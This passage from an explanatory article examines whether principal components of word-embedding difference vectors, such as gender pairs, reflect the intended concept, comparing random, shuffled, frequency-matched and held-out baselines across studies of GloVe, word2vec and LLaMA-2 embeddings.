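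Researchers don't know the true direction in a real embedding, so they can't compute the cosine with it. They can instead split the list of pairs in half and compare the PC1s of the two halves. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (2026) warns that even a component that clearly stands out may be imperfectly aligned with the signal, and it uses agreement between independent estimates to decide how many components to keep. Each half has fewer pairs than the full list, so it must pass a higher threshold. In the worked example, five pairs give a cosine of 0.70 with the true direction, so the PC1s of two five-pair halves would have a cosine of only about 0.49 with each other. Moderate agreement between halves is compatible with a fairly good direction from the full list.

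*James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* (Goldberg and Kercheval, 2023) reduces the error in PC1 by pulling it towards a target vector chosen in advance. In simulations with 40 observations, a target 45 degrees from the true direction brought the estimate about 4 degrees closer to it. For word pairs, the target could be a gender direction from a separate list.

All of these cosines depend on the noise being equal in every direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* gives unequal noise as one reason that counting the eigenvalues above the chance level is often too simplistic. For example, if the data had an unrelated spike of 200 alongside the concept's spike of 60, the concept would be mostly in the second component.

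### Vectors that are not independent

So far, each vector has been drawn independently. If the vectors depend on each other, random data can produce a dominant component even in a perfectly isotropic space. The standard example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the PCA spectrum of a random walk. For a long walk in many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. PC1 therefore accounts for 61% and PC2 for 15%, even though the steps have no preferred direction. This happens because nearby points share nearly all their steps and distant points share few, so the largest variation is between the beginning and the end of the walk. The result doesn't require isotropic steps, and it also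 holds approximately for short walks and centred data. For a walk of ten points, the same algebra gives PC1 62% of the variance after centring.

The first component explains almost the same share of the variance for the ten gender pairs as for vectors built by taking random steps. This is a coincidence, because the gender pairs were not built that way, but it shows that the share means little unless we know how the vectors were produced.

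Researchers have made this mistake in work on neural networks. In *The purposeful drunkard*, a researcher describes plotting the top two components of a sampling process that every other measurement suggested was unbiased. The plot had a smooth, striking shape, and the researcher and a colleague concluded that the process had a hidden direction of bias. A simulated random walk later produced similar pictures. The post adds that people have also read meaning into this kind of curve when plotting a network's activations from layer to layer, where each layer adds its output to the previous state, much like a step in a walk.

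The right comparison for a sequence is a simulated random walk with the same number of points. A reader's comment on the post proposes shuffling the data to break up their correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after, but this would not have prevented the mistake. Shuffling destroys the dependence between neighbouring points that made PC1 large, so even a random walk would have a much larger first eigenvalue than its shuffled version.

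Word lists can have a similar problem when several pairs reuse a word. Suppose that a list subtracts ten unrelated words from the same word p, and that all the word vectors are independent and isotropic. Every difference contains p, which contributes half of its squared length on average, so any two differences have a cosine of about 0.5. By the cosine formula, PC1 then has 55% of the variance before centring, but the direction the differences share is only the vector of p. Random pairs made from twenty separate words would put the chance level at 14%, which would make the 55% look like evidence of a concept. A fair baseline has to repeat a randomly chosen word in the same way.

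## What do random and re-paired words show in static embeddings?

The 2016 comparison used random vectors, so it could not show whether the differences between ten arbitrary pairs of real words would also point in a common direction. Dev and Phillips tested real words in an appendix to *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. They trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on a copy of Wikipedia with 4.57 billion tokens (roughly, words) and kept the 100,000 most frequent words.

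### Random words in GloVe

They compared ten differences between gendered words, such as woman minus man, with three control sets of ten vectors each. The first set paired gendered words with random words, such as "woman" with "chair". The second paired random words with each other, and they averaged the results over 100 draws because single draws varied more. The third consisted of random vectors of length one.

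For the gender pairs, the first singular value was almost twice the second, and the later values declined gradually. A singular value is the square root of the sum of squared projections along a component, so the first component had almost four times the variance of the second. The drop after the first value was smaller for the half-random pairs, and there was no significant drop for the random word pairs or the random vectors. Dev and Phillips concluded that there is roughly one important gender direction.

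However, these singular values describe projections of all 100,000 word vectors, not the ten differences themselves. The researchers used the differences only to define the subspace onto which they projected the word vectors. This subspace contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of the ten differences. The singular values therefore depend on which subspace the differences span, not on how similar their directions are. In two dimensions, for example, (5, 1) and (5, −1) point in nearly the same direction, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. Both pairs span the whole plane, so projecting a vocabulary onto it gives the same singular values for either pair.

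The drop for gender therefore means that the whole vocabulary varies more along one direction in this subspace than along the others. This is plausible because many nouns and first names carry gender, but it is a different claim from saying that the ten pairs share a direction. The two analyses can pick different directions. If the vocabulary in the example varied mostly vertically, its top direction would be vertical, although (5, 1) and (5, −1) are nearly horizontal. The paper uses the top direction of the differences in its main text but accepts the top direction of the projected vocabulary in its appendix. It also doesn't centre the vocabulary, so the average word vector may contribute to the first singular value.

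The random word pairs show that no single direction dominates this GloVe embedding as much as in the earlier example, where one direction carried 40% of the vocabulary's variance. If one did, the subspace of ten random differences would contain most of that direction, and the first singular value would be several times the second. Averaging over 100 draws wouldn't hide this drop, because nearly every draw would have it. However, the average doesn't show how much individual draws vary.

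The half-random pairs are harder to interpret because the gendered words are also mostly common words for people, so the drop may not be just a diluted gender effect. Let ā be the average vector of the gendered words and μ the average of the vocabulary. Subtracting a gendered word's vector from a random word's vector gives μ − ā on average, so all ten differences share a direction that separates ordinary vocabulary from common words for people. Pairing random words with ten names of vegetables would also produce a shared direction.

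### How stretched is the Google News embedding?

The ten pairs of 2016 came from a different embedding, trained on Google News. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) measured how much of the variance of all that embedding's word vectors lies along directions for gender, race and class, each computed as the mean difference of a list of pairs. Gender explained 0.57% of the variance, race 0.48% and class 0.47%. Even the top principal component of the whole vocabulary explained only 3.65%. If the variance were spread evenly over 300 dimensions, each dimension would explain 0.33%.

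These numbers give a rough estimate of the missing random-pair baseline. No direction has more than 3.65% of the variance, so the variance must be spread over at least about 27 directions. In that most concentrated case, ten random differences would behave like ten random vectors in 27 dimensions. If positions are normally distributed, PC1 would have about 22% of the differences' variance on average and would exceed 30% in only about one draw in a hundred. The ten gender pairs have 60.5%, twice that 30%, even though the estimate assumes the worst case.

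The estimate is less certain because Kozlowski and colleagues used all the words in the embedding, while Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only frequent ones, which may vary along fewer directions. But only a very different covariance matrix would close the gap.

The same figures show that the gender direction is distinct from the vocabulary's top component. If the two had a cosine of c, the gender direction would account for at least c² × 3.65% of the variance. It accounts for only 0.57%, so c is at most 0.40 and the two directions are at least 66 degrees apart. Random differences have the same variance shares as the vocabulary, so on average 0.57% of their squared length lies along the gender direction. For the gender pairs, PC1 accounts for about a hundred times as much. The two gender directions come from different lists and methods, so the ratio is approximate, but it is good evidence that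 the ten pairs share something that arbitrary pairs don't.

### What re-pairing changes

A random pair replaces the concept words altogether. A shuffled pair keeps them and changes only their partners, for example by subtracting "king" from "woman" and "he" from "queen". Let a₁, …, aₙ be the vectors of the female words and b₁, …, bₙ those of the male words, with averages ā and b̄. After a shuffle, aᵢ has a new partner b_π(i), where π is a reordering of the numbers 1 to n. Each male word still appears exactly once, so the mean difference is

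m = average of (aᵢ − b_π(i)) = ā − b̄,

whatever the order. Shuffling can't change the part that the differences share.

It can change the residuals. Write each word as its group's average plus a deviation, aᵢ = ā + αᵢ and bᵢ = b̄ + βᵢ. The difference for pair i is then m + αᵢ − β_π(i), and the average squared length of the residuals is

V_A + V_B − 2K,

where V_A and V_B are the average squared lengths of the two groups' deviations, and K is the average of αᵢ · β_π(i). Only K depends on the pairing. It is large when partners depart from their groups in the same way, as "queen" and "king" do by both being royal. Subtracting one from the other then cancels the royalty. Averaged over all possible shuffles, K is zero, because the deviations in each group sum to zero.

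The invented coordinates from the first section show the effect. The true pairs had differences of (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 0), and PC1 accounted for 97% of their total squared length. Subtracting "man" from "she", "king" from "woman" and "he" from "queen" gives (3, 1), (4, −4) and (6, 3). Both sets sum to (13, 0), so the mean difference is the same. But the total squared length rises from 59 to 87, with the whole increase coming from the residuals, and PC1's share falls to 71%. PC1 also tilts 8 degrees away from the mean difference.

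If the gender component of a list disappears after shuffling, the shared direction is still present, but other variation that the original pairing cancelled now outweighs it. Suppose m accounts for half of the total squared length in the true pairs, as it roughly did for the ten pairs from Google News. If shuffling doubles the average squared length of the differences, m will account for only a quarter, and some other direction may account for more. A shuffled-pair baseline therefore tests whether the right partners matter. Researchers need random pairs to test whether the shared direction exceeds the general structure of the embedding.

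Shuffling can also increase PC1's share. Suppose m contributes 1 unit of squared length and the residuals contribute 4, spread thinly over many directions. PC1 then has little more than a fifth of the total. If both groups also vary strongly along one direction, subtracting true partners may cancel that variation, and shuffling would then restore it. If this adds 4 units along that direction, the new PC1 has at least 4 of 9 units, or 44%, even though it is unrelated to the concept.

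These results apply to shuffles that keep the female words on one side and the male words on the other. A looser shuffle could draw partners from all twenty words, which would produce some same-gender pairs, such as "woman" and "mother". Roughly half of the gender contribution would remain, because each word would still have a 10 in 19 chance of getting a partner of the other gender, and PCA ignores the order within a pair.

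### Shuffled pairs in the *New York Times*

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, ran the comparison on the embedding differences themselves. They collected 178 word lists that researchers use to measure bias from 18 earlier works. For this experiment, they trained 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, about 7.2 million words. They repeated the training on 20 bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the articles with replacement. Their PCA centered each word pair on its midpoint, which kept the mean difference.

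With the ten gender pairs from 2016 in their original order, a single component dominated. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners, no single component dominated, but the variance explained by successive components still fell more steeply than for random words. This matches the algebra for a list with a real mean difference and well-chosen partners. The shuffled pairs fall between the true and random ones because shuffling preserves the mean difference m but loses the cancellation that well-chosen partners provide.

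For a list of eight social-class pairs, including rich and poor, the shuffled pairs instead had a larger first component than the intended ones. Judging by the lists in the appendix, this may be because the shuffle matched "luxury" with "poorest", "richest" with "inexpensive" and "affluent" with "cheap", so several differences contrast a word for people with a word for goods. The original order mostly paired words of the same kind, such as "expensive" with "inexpensive". If this explanation is right, the larger component is a contrast between people and goods, and its size would be a poor reason to prefer the shuffled list.

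According to the text, shuffling surname pairs makes no significant difference, although the plot's caption is less clear. Chinese and Hispanic surnames have no natural partners, so K should be near zero in any order. First names behave similarly. Dev and Phillips paired ten male and ten female names at random and got a spectrum much like that of true gender pairs.

The main limitation is the number of shuffles, since the appendix gives only one shuffled order for each list in the plot. The error bars show variation between the 20 trained models, not how much the result depends on the particular shuffle, and ten pairs allow more than 3.6 million orders. The printed orders also leave some true pairs together: "mother" with "father" and "female" with "male" in the gender list, and "richer" with "poorer" and "affluence" with "poverty" in the class list. A random shuffle leaves one true pair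 on average. The extra pairs probably make the gender contrast look slightly weaker than it is, but it would take many shuffles to know how typical this one is.

Antoniak and Mimno also ranked the vocabulary by cosine with PC1 for each kind of pair, using a different shuffle for the gender words.

| Pairs | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Original gender pairs | herself (0.50), ms, her, she, pregnant | his (−0.42), himself, syndergaard, baseball, pitching |
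| Random pairs | likelihood (0.36), eurozone, incentive, downturn, setback | danced (−0.59), garcia, hood, tales, photographed |
| Shuffled gender pairs | outcomes (0.26), son, father, mother, aunt | md (−0.39), garcia, hood, male, potentially |

PC1 of the original pairs separates female from male words, but it also picks up some baseball-related words, such as "Syndergaard", the name of a New York pitcher. PC1 of the shuffled pairs puts "father" and "mother" at the same end, so it has more to do with family than with gender. "Garcia" and "hood" are at one end of both the random and the shuffled lists, which suggests that PC1 partly reflects a general direction of the embedding when the pairing is broken.

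The random list shows how easy it is to read too much into such rankings. The direction behind it came from twenty unrelated words, including "canoe", "bilingual", "caesar" and "brush". Yet someone who saw only the list's extreme words might well say the direction runs from economics to the arts, and "danced" has a stronger cosine with it than any word in the table has with the gender direction.

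### Distant groups of words

Antoniak and Mimno also tested artificial word lists. They built each list from a random word and its four nearest neighbours, then paired it with another list made the same way. One pair was "mile", "miles", "yards", "yard" and "feet" with "example", "instance", "purposes", "explanation" and "shorthand". For lists of nouns with similar frequencies from a Wikipedia corpus, PC1 tended to explain a smaller share of the variance when the two lists were more similar, as measured by the cosine between their average vectors (correlation −0.67).

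The algebra of re-pairing explains most of this. If the two group averages have the same length L and a cosine of s, then |m|² = 2L²(1 − s). So groups that are further apart have a larger mean difference, and if each group is compact, the residuals are small. Five words about distance and five about examples will have a dominant first component however they are paired. At equal similarity, PC1 generally explained more variance in the artificial lists than in the published ones. List length could account for some of that gap, since with five pairs PC1 always explains at least 20%, but the result still makes it harder to treat a large share as a sign of a well-chosen concept.

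In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the experiments from the description and from correspondence with Antoniak, because the original code was not public. They confirmed that the ordered gender pairs have a dominant component and that explained variance declines more smoothly across components for the shuffled pairs. They also found cases in which the shuffled pairs' components explained more variance. In their shuffled gender list, "she" and "his" ranked next to each other at the same end of PC1. Gender words such as "her" also appeared on the shuffled list's second component, but not on that of the original pairs. This fits the idea that the gender difference is still present after shuffling but is no longer the first component.

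The reproduction differed from the original in two main ways. Van der Togt and colleagues could not match the vocabulary sizes, getting 109,713 words for the *New York Times* instead of 162,998. The negative relation between similarity and explained variance also held for the newspaper and Wikipedia texts but was nearly absent, or slightly positive, for two collections of book reviews. The relation can vary because explained variance also depends on how compact the groups are. Their plot of explained variance reused the shuffled orders printed in 2021, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show what other shuffles would give.

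### Forty relations

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) ran a broader version of this comparison, using the Google News vectors and forty relations with about fifty word pairs each. The relations cover inflection (such as singular and plural), derivation (such as adding a suffix), encyclopedic facts (such as countries and their capitals) and lexicographic relations (such as synonyms and antonyms). For each relation, they averaged the cosines between the pairs' difference vectors.

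| Pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| End words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

For encyclopedic relations, shuffling removes only about a seventh of the agreement. Most of the agreement arises because countries lie in one region of the embedding and capitals in another, so France minus Beijing points in roughly the same direction as France minus Paris. Fifty shuffled differences with an average cosine of 0.170 have a PC1 share of at least 19%, compared with 21% for the true pairs and 4% for isotropic noise in 300 dimensions. A list of countries with the wrong capitals would therefore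 exceed the isotropic baseline by almost as much as the correct list.

The rows with one random word explain the half-random control in GloVe. Real words on only one side of each pair are enough to produce agreement, and for encyclopedic relations, pairs with random start words score slightly higher than the true pairs. The drop that Dev and Phillips saw for pairs such as "chair" and "woman" is therefore weak evidence about gender.

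When both words were random, the average cosine between differences was 0.000. Fournier and colleagues take this to confirm that differences are unlikely to agree by chance. That is true of agreement in sign, but the first component could still dominate, because the positive and negative cosines of randomly ordered pairs cancel even if all the differences lie along one line. The variance figures from Kozlowski and colleagues are better evidence of whether it dominates.

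To isolate the effect of pairing, Fournier and colleagues compared the cosines between differences from true word pairs with those from shuffled pairs. They used 50 shuffles, all of which avoided true pairs. Their score is the probability that a cosine from the true set exceeds one from a shuffled set, so 0.5 is chance. The true pairs scored 0.851 for inflection, 0.679 for derivation, 0.559 for encyclopedic relations and 0.539 for lexicographic ones. The agreement among inflection differences therefore depends heavily on correct pairing, but most of the agreement among country-capital differences does not.

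A researcher who only wants a direction that separates capitals from countries can use the mean difference, which is the same for every pairing, so a failed shuffle test is not a problem. It is a problem for the claim that adding the direction to France leads to Paris rather than another capital, because that claim depends on which words are paired. Gender directions are usually used to separate groups of words, so they can still be useful if they fail the test.

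### Word frequency as a shared direction

Word frequency is probably the best-documented source of general structure in static embeddings. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia and ran PCA on words from every frequency range. The top two components closely followed frequency. The researchers then shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which destroys the associations between words but leaves their counts unchanged, and trained again. The pattern became even clearer, so the training methods produce it whether or not frequent words have related meanings.

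Other work finds similar directions. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) studied four texts, including *War and Peace*, and found that PC1 of their GloVe vectors separates rare names such as "gerasim" from common words such as "any" and "than". *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applied independent component analysis, a method related to PCA, to word2vec vectors and found an axis that seems to represent word frequency more than any meaning.

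Frequency can affect a gender direction because male words are usually more common than female ones. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports 11.8 million uses of "he" in Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". "Man" and "son" are each almost twice as common as "woman" and "daughter", although "girl" and "female" are more common than "boy" and "male". If an embedding has a frequency direction, most of the male-female difference vectors will point the same way along it. Re-pairing the words changes neither the mean difference nor the average frequency gap between the two groups, so a shuffled-pair baseline can't separate gender from frequency.

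Experiments on the training text show that word frequency can substantially affect measured gender bias. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted sentences containing "he" until "he" was rarer than "she", then measured bias by whether a word's vector was closer to "she" or "he". In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could come out as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Valentini, Rosati and colleagues found that frequent words still came out as male in the randomly ordered text, where no word has any real association with gender.

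Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, directly tested how word frequency affects difference vectors. They duplicated sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe. The length of boy minus girl changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man minus woman, and its cosines with the other gender differences changed more than the cosines among those other differences. Retraining alone may change a vector by roughly 1.8%, so the effect of frequency looks real but modest here. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the second principal component of strongly gendered words before removing the gender direction reduced bias further. However, they chose that component because removing it worked best, not because of a measured correlation with frequency.

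Dev and Phillips tried to remove the gender difference from the text by randomly swapping the words in 75 gender pairs. If each occurrence has an even chance of being swapped, the two words in a pair have the same expected frequency and contexts, so their difference should be mostly noise. The swaps only "somewhat" reduced the gap between the first component and the rest. Some of the remaining gap could be due to gender, because the printed list of swaps omits "his", but training noise may also be larger in some directions.

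### Matching the random words

Random pairs can test for the effect of frequency only if their words are as frequent as those in the concept pairs. Most words in a vocabulary are rare. Of the roughly 222,000 words that occur at least 100 times in the Wikipedia text of Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, more than half occur fewer than 320 times. Pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary will therefore consist mostly of rare words, while the gender list contains some of the most common words in English. Rare words also have noisier vectors, at least in word2vec, which would flatten the control's spectrum and make it too easy to beat.

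A better control replaces each word with another of similar frequency. If "son" is twice as common as "daughter", the replacement for "son" should be about twice as common as the replacement for "daughter". The control pairs then keep the frequency gap but have no shared gender difference. If they produce a similar PC1 in a similar direction, frequency is a likely explanation. Pronouns are difficult to match because, apart from the gendered words, only 117 words in that corpus occur more than a million times. A researcher could instead leave out the pronoun pairs and check whether the direction changes.

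Random pairs also need to match the gender pairs in part of speech. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) found that the first principal component of a Czech-to-English translation system's word vectors separates nouns from verbs. Gender pairs match nouns with nouns and pronouns with pronouns, so this contrast mostly cancels when their vectors are subtracted. Unmatched random pairs include many nouns paired with verbs, so the first component of their differences may reflect grammar. This error goes the other way, making the baseline too hard to beat.

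Even matched random words are usually less alike than true partners, which share both a topic and a part of speech. Antonym pairs are more like true partners because they also tend to share both. Kozlowski and colleagues extracted 1,775 antonym pairs from the WordNet database to compare their gender and class directions with other contrasts. One could draw sets of ten pairs from such a list, excluding the gendered ones, to measure how large the first component is when the words in each pair are related but the contrasts differ between pairs.

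## Is a component that beats the baseline the intended concept?

If a list of gender pairs gives a clearly larger PC1 than random pairs, the differences within the gender pairs have something in common that those within random pairs don't. What they have in common may be age, formality, frequency or spelling, as well as or instead of gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to statistical tests of whether language models represent concepts as directions. They argue that rejecting a random structure gives limited insight into whether the proposed structure is there.

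### A gender list that mostly measures formality

Suppose an embedding has one axis for gender and one for formality, and a researcher picks the pairs "lady" and "guy", "mother" and "dad", and "madam" and "dude". Every pair differs in gender, but the female word is also always more formal. Let the differences have the invented coordinates (2, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number is gender and the second is formality. The uncentred PC1 then accounts for 98.6% of the total sum of squares, which makes it look like an excellent gender direction, but it lies 58 degrees from the gender axis and 32 degrees from the formality axis.

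Projecting some other differences onto this PC1 exposes the problem:

| Difference | Gender | Formality | Position along PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother minus father | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| father minus dad | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| mum minus father | 2 | −2 | −0.6 |

The component puts "father" further from "dad", though both are male, than from "mother", and it ranks "mum" as more male than "father". A quick check with an ordinary gender pair would miss this, because "mother" and "father" come out in the right order. Comparing against random pairs can't reveal it, because they have no consistent difference in formality either. Shuffling the pairs can't help, because every female word on the list is more formal than every male one, however they are paired.

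Balancing the list so that the male word is the formal one in half the pairs removes formality from the mean difference but not from PC1. Suppose "lady" minus "guy" is (2, 3) and "gal" minus "gentleman" is (2, −3), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is formality. Their mean is (2, 0), which is pure gender. But PCA squares the projections, so the two formality differences add up instead of cancelling, and PC1 points along formality with 18/26, or 69%, of the total sum of squares. To keep formality out of PC1, the words have to match in formality within each pair ("lady" with "gentleman", "gal" with "guy").

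The words within each of the ten pairs from 2016 are fairly well matched in formality but not in frequency, since "he" is more than three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia. Spelling could matter too, because fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters. In a list that pairs "actress", "princess" and "lioness" with their male counterparts, the female words all share a suffix.

### Directions from other words

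One way to check what a direction represents is to recompute it from words that carry the same concept but probably not the same confounds. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips took the ten most common male and ten most common female first names in their GloVe vocabulary, leaving out ambiguous ones such as "Hope", and subtracted the average male vector from the average female one. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.809 with PC1 of their ten gendered word pairs.

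This cosine is far higher than two unrelated directions would give, so the lists have something in common. It's also about what we would expect from two imperfect estimates of the same direction. If each estimate had a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and their errors were unrelated, their cosine with each other would be 0.81. Formality is an unlikely explanation because names hardly vary in formality. Frequency is harder to exclude because male names, too, may well be more common in Wikipedia than female ones.

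Names introduce their own confounds. Dev and Phillips also computed a direction from names popular in the early 1900s and names popular around 2000, and it aligned with words about age. Directions computed from Hispanic and European-American names aligned with words such as "latino". A gender list with older women's names and younger men's names would therefore mix age into its direction.

They also tested whether removing a direction found from one kind of word, names or gendered words, affects bias measured with the other. They ranked occupations by similarity to the average male word and by similarity to the average female word, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that gender makes no difference to the order. Removing the direction found from names raised the correlation for gendered words from 0.798 to 0.943, and removing the direction found from gendered words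 raised the correlation for names from 0.832 to 0.935. If a direction reflected only a quirk of its own word list, removing it would not raise the correlation for the other list this much.

PC1 does not capture the intended concept for every word list. In *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, Sedoc and Ungar (2019) used ELMo and BERT, two early contextual models. These models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so PCA can run on a list of just two words. PC1 cleanly separated occurrences of "man" from occurrences of "woman". When they added "boy" and "girl", PC1 separated adults from children but did not separate "boy" from "girl". When they instead added "Mary" and "John" to "man" and "woman", PC1 separated names from other words.

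These analyses pooled all the word vectors without subtracting partners. Subtracting them would have cancelled most of the age contrast. A finding more relevant to paired lists is that occurrences of "man" and "woman" separated well along the top two components of "Mary" and "John", but not along those of "male" and "female". Sedoc and Ungar suggest that people rarely use "male" and "female" as words for people, and use them instead for animals ("the male parrot") or for exceptions to a stereotype ("the male model"). It's also possible that the top components of "male" and "female" mostly reflected differences between the sentences. Either way, dictionary meaning is a poor guide to which pairs will work. Sedoc and Ungar also note that a long list of names outweighs a short list of pronouns in a pooled PCA, and the same is true of pooled differences.

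Even two lists of word pairs that are both about gender can produce different directions. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, computed one PC1 from pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". They then removed gender only from words that projected more strongly onto the stereotype direction. Among strongly gendered analogies, this kept 94.9% of the appropriate ones, such as king and queen, and 36.7% of the biased ones. With the word list from 2016, the same debiasing method kept 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. The rule could not have sorted the words if the two directions had been the same, so "the gender direction" needs a more exact definition.

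### How much depends on the choice of pairs

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, used each of the ten pairs from 2016 separately to label 320 professions as male or female in the Google News embedding. They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 when they projected professions onto the difference vector with all word vectors scaled to length one, 0.42 without the scaling, and 0.29 for a measure based on each profession's neighbours. With the unscaled projection, "surgeon" is labelled male using "she" and "he" but female using "woman" and "man". With either projection, only about a quarter of the professions got the same label from all ten pairs.

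Changing the pair also shifted a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the measure. Even when only the capitalization changed, from "gal" and "guy" to "Gal" and "Guy", the two sets of labels had almost no agreement (kappa 0.03).

Some disagreement is inevitable if the differences are only roughly parallel. Judging by the effect of centring, the average cosine between the ten gender differences is about 0.45. Two directions with that cosine would give the same label to about 65% of words scattered evenly around them, a kappa of about 0.3. The labels for the professions agreed more often than that. Many professions probably also have little gender association, so a small change of direction can flip their label.

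Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the unscaled measure is robust, and that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect. Their argument depends on the pairs having roughly the same difference vector. The kappa of 0.42 suggests that this assumption fails often enough to matter in a real embedding.

Zhang and colleagues tested single pairs, but combining pairs gives more consistent results. If every two differences have a cosine of c, the mean differences of two separate lists of k pairs have a cosine of kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). For c = 0.45 and five pairs in each list, that is 0.80. A conclusion about one profession from one pair is therefore unreliable, while a direction from ten pairs is much more stable. That direction can still be wrong, because averaging reduces the quirks of individual pairs but keeps any confound they share. In the *New York Times*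 vectors, for example, PC1 of the same ten pairs also ranked baseball words near its male end.

The choice of words also affects measures based on averages. Van der Togt and colleagues took lists of female words from different papers and measured how close each list's average vector was to "unpleasantness". The results varied greatly between lists, even though all of them were supposed to represent the same category.

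### Testing on pairs left out of the direction

A pair used to compute a direction will align with it to some extent even if the pairs share no concept. If ten differences are perpendicular and equal in length, each has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with their mean. This exceeds the ±0.06 expected for unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions only because each difference is included in the mean.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of work on concept directions, uses made-up nonsense categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". It plots the words against directions computed from those same words, and the result looks much like a published plot for animals and mammals. A reader commented that this resemblance was almost inevitable because the plotted words had determined the axes.

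A researcher can leave out one pair, compute the direction from the others, and project the left-out pair's difference onto it. Repeating this for every pair gives a set of held-out projections to compare with projections of random-pair differences onto the same directions. With PC1, the remaining pairs must also fix the sign, for example by reversing PC1 if it points away from their mean difference. The test then checks whether the pairs point the same way along the line, which the variance spectrum can't show.

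Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ran this test on the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model has one unembedding vector for each of its 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It scores each possible next token by the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with a vector for the preceding text. They tested 27 concepts with 4 to 63 word pairs each, including 11 pairs for male and female. Most of the concepts came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs. They projected each pair's difference onto the mean difference of the concept's other pairs, rather than onto PC1, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs.

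They also replaced the dot product a · b with aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is equivalent to taking the dot product after whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. Whitening removes the main difficulty with random pairs, the uneven variance of their differences. Random-pair differences have covariance 2Σ, so after whitening, their projections onto any unit vector have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. The baseline therefore has the same spread for every concept.

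The held-out pairs aligned with their concept's direction substantially better than random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing and part, such as "bus" and "seats". Park and colleagues show the results as histograms without a significance test. Their comparison is probably conservative in one respect, because they didn't divide the projections by the length of the differences, and the words in a concept pair tend to be closer together than random words.

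One of the 26 successful concepts is word frequency, which Park and colleagues built from 32 pairs of common and less common synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". The test showed that these pairs share a direction, as it did for gender, so passing doesn't show whether a direction represents frequency or gender. With the ordinary dot product, the frequency direction was also quite similar to the directions of many supposedly unrelated concepts. Whitening made these similarities much smaller, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that after whitening even nonsense concepts and untrained vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine there is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. This criticism doesn't affect the held-out test, because a left-out pair that lines up is more informative if unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular by default.

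The test also gives little evidence about whether the words are paired correctly, since re-pairing them leaves the mean difference unchanged. A list of countries with the wrong capitals would probably pass as well.

Park and colleagues also added a concept's direction, multiplied by Σ⁻¹, to the model's vector for the preceding text. Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the probability of "King" relative to "king". Much of this result follows from the projections, so it is only partly independent evidence. The log ratio of the two words' probabilities is the dot product of the text vector with queen minus king. Adding α times the direction therefore raises that log ratio by exactly α times the whitened projection of queen minus king.

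The effect on the rest of the vocabulary is more informative. After "Long live the", the five most likely next tokens with the strongest addition were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". Royalty or playing cards would also link "king" with "queen", but wouldn't explain "lady" and "women". In another check, the French-to-Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male-to-female direction did not.

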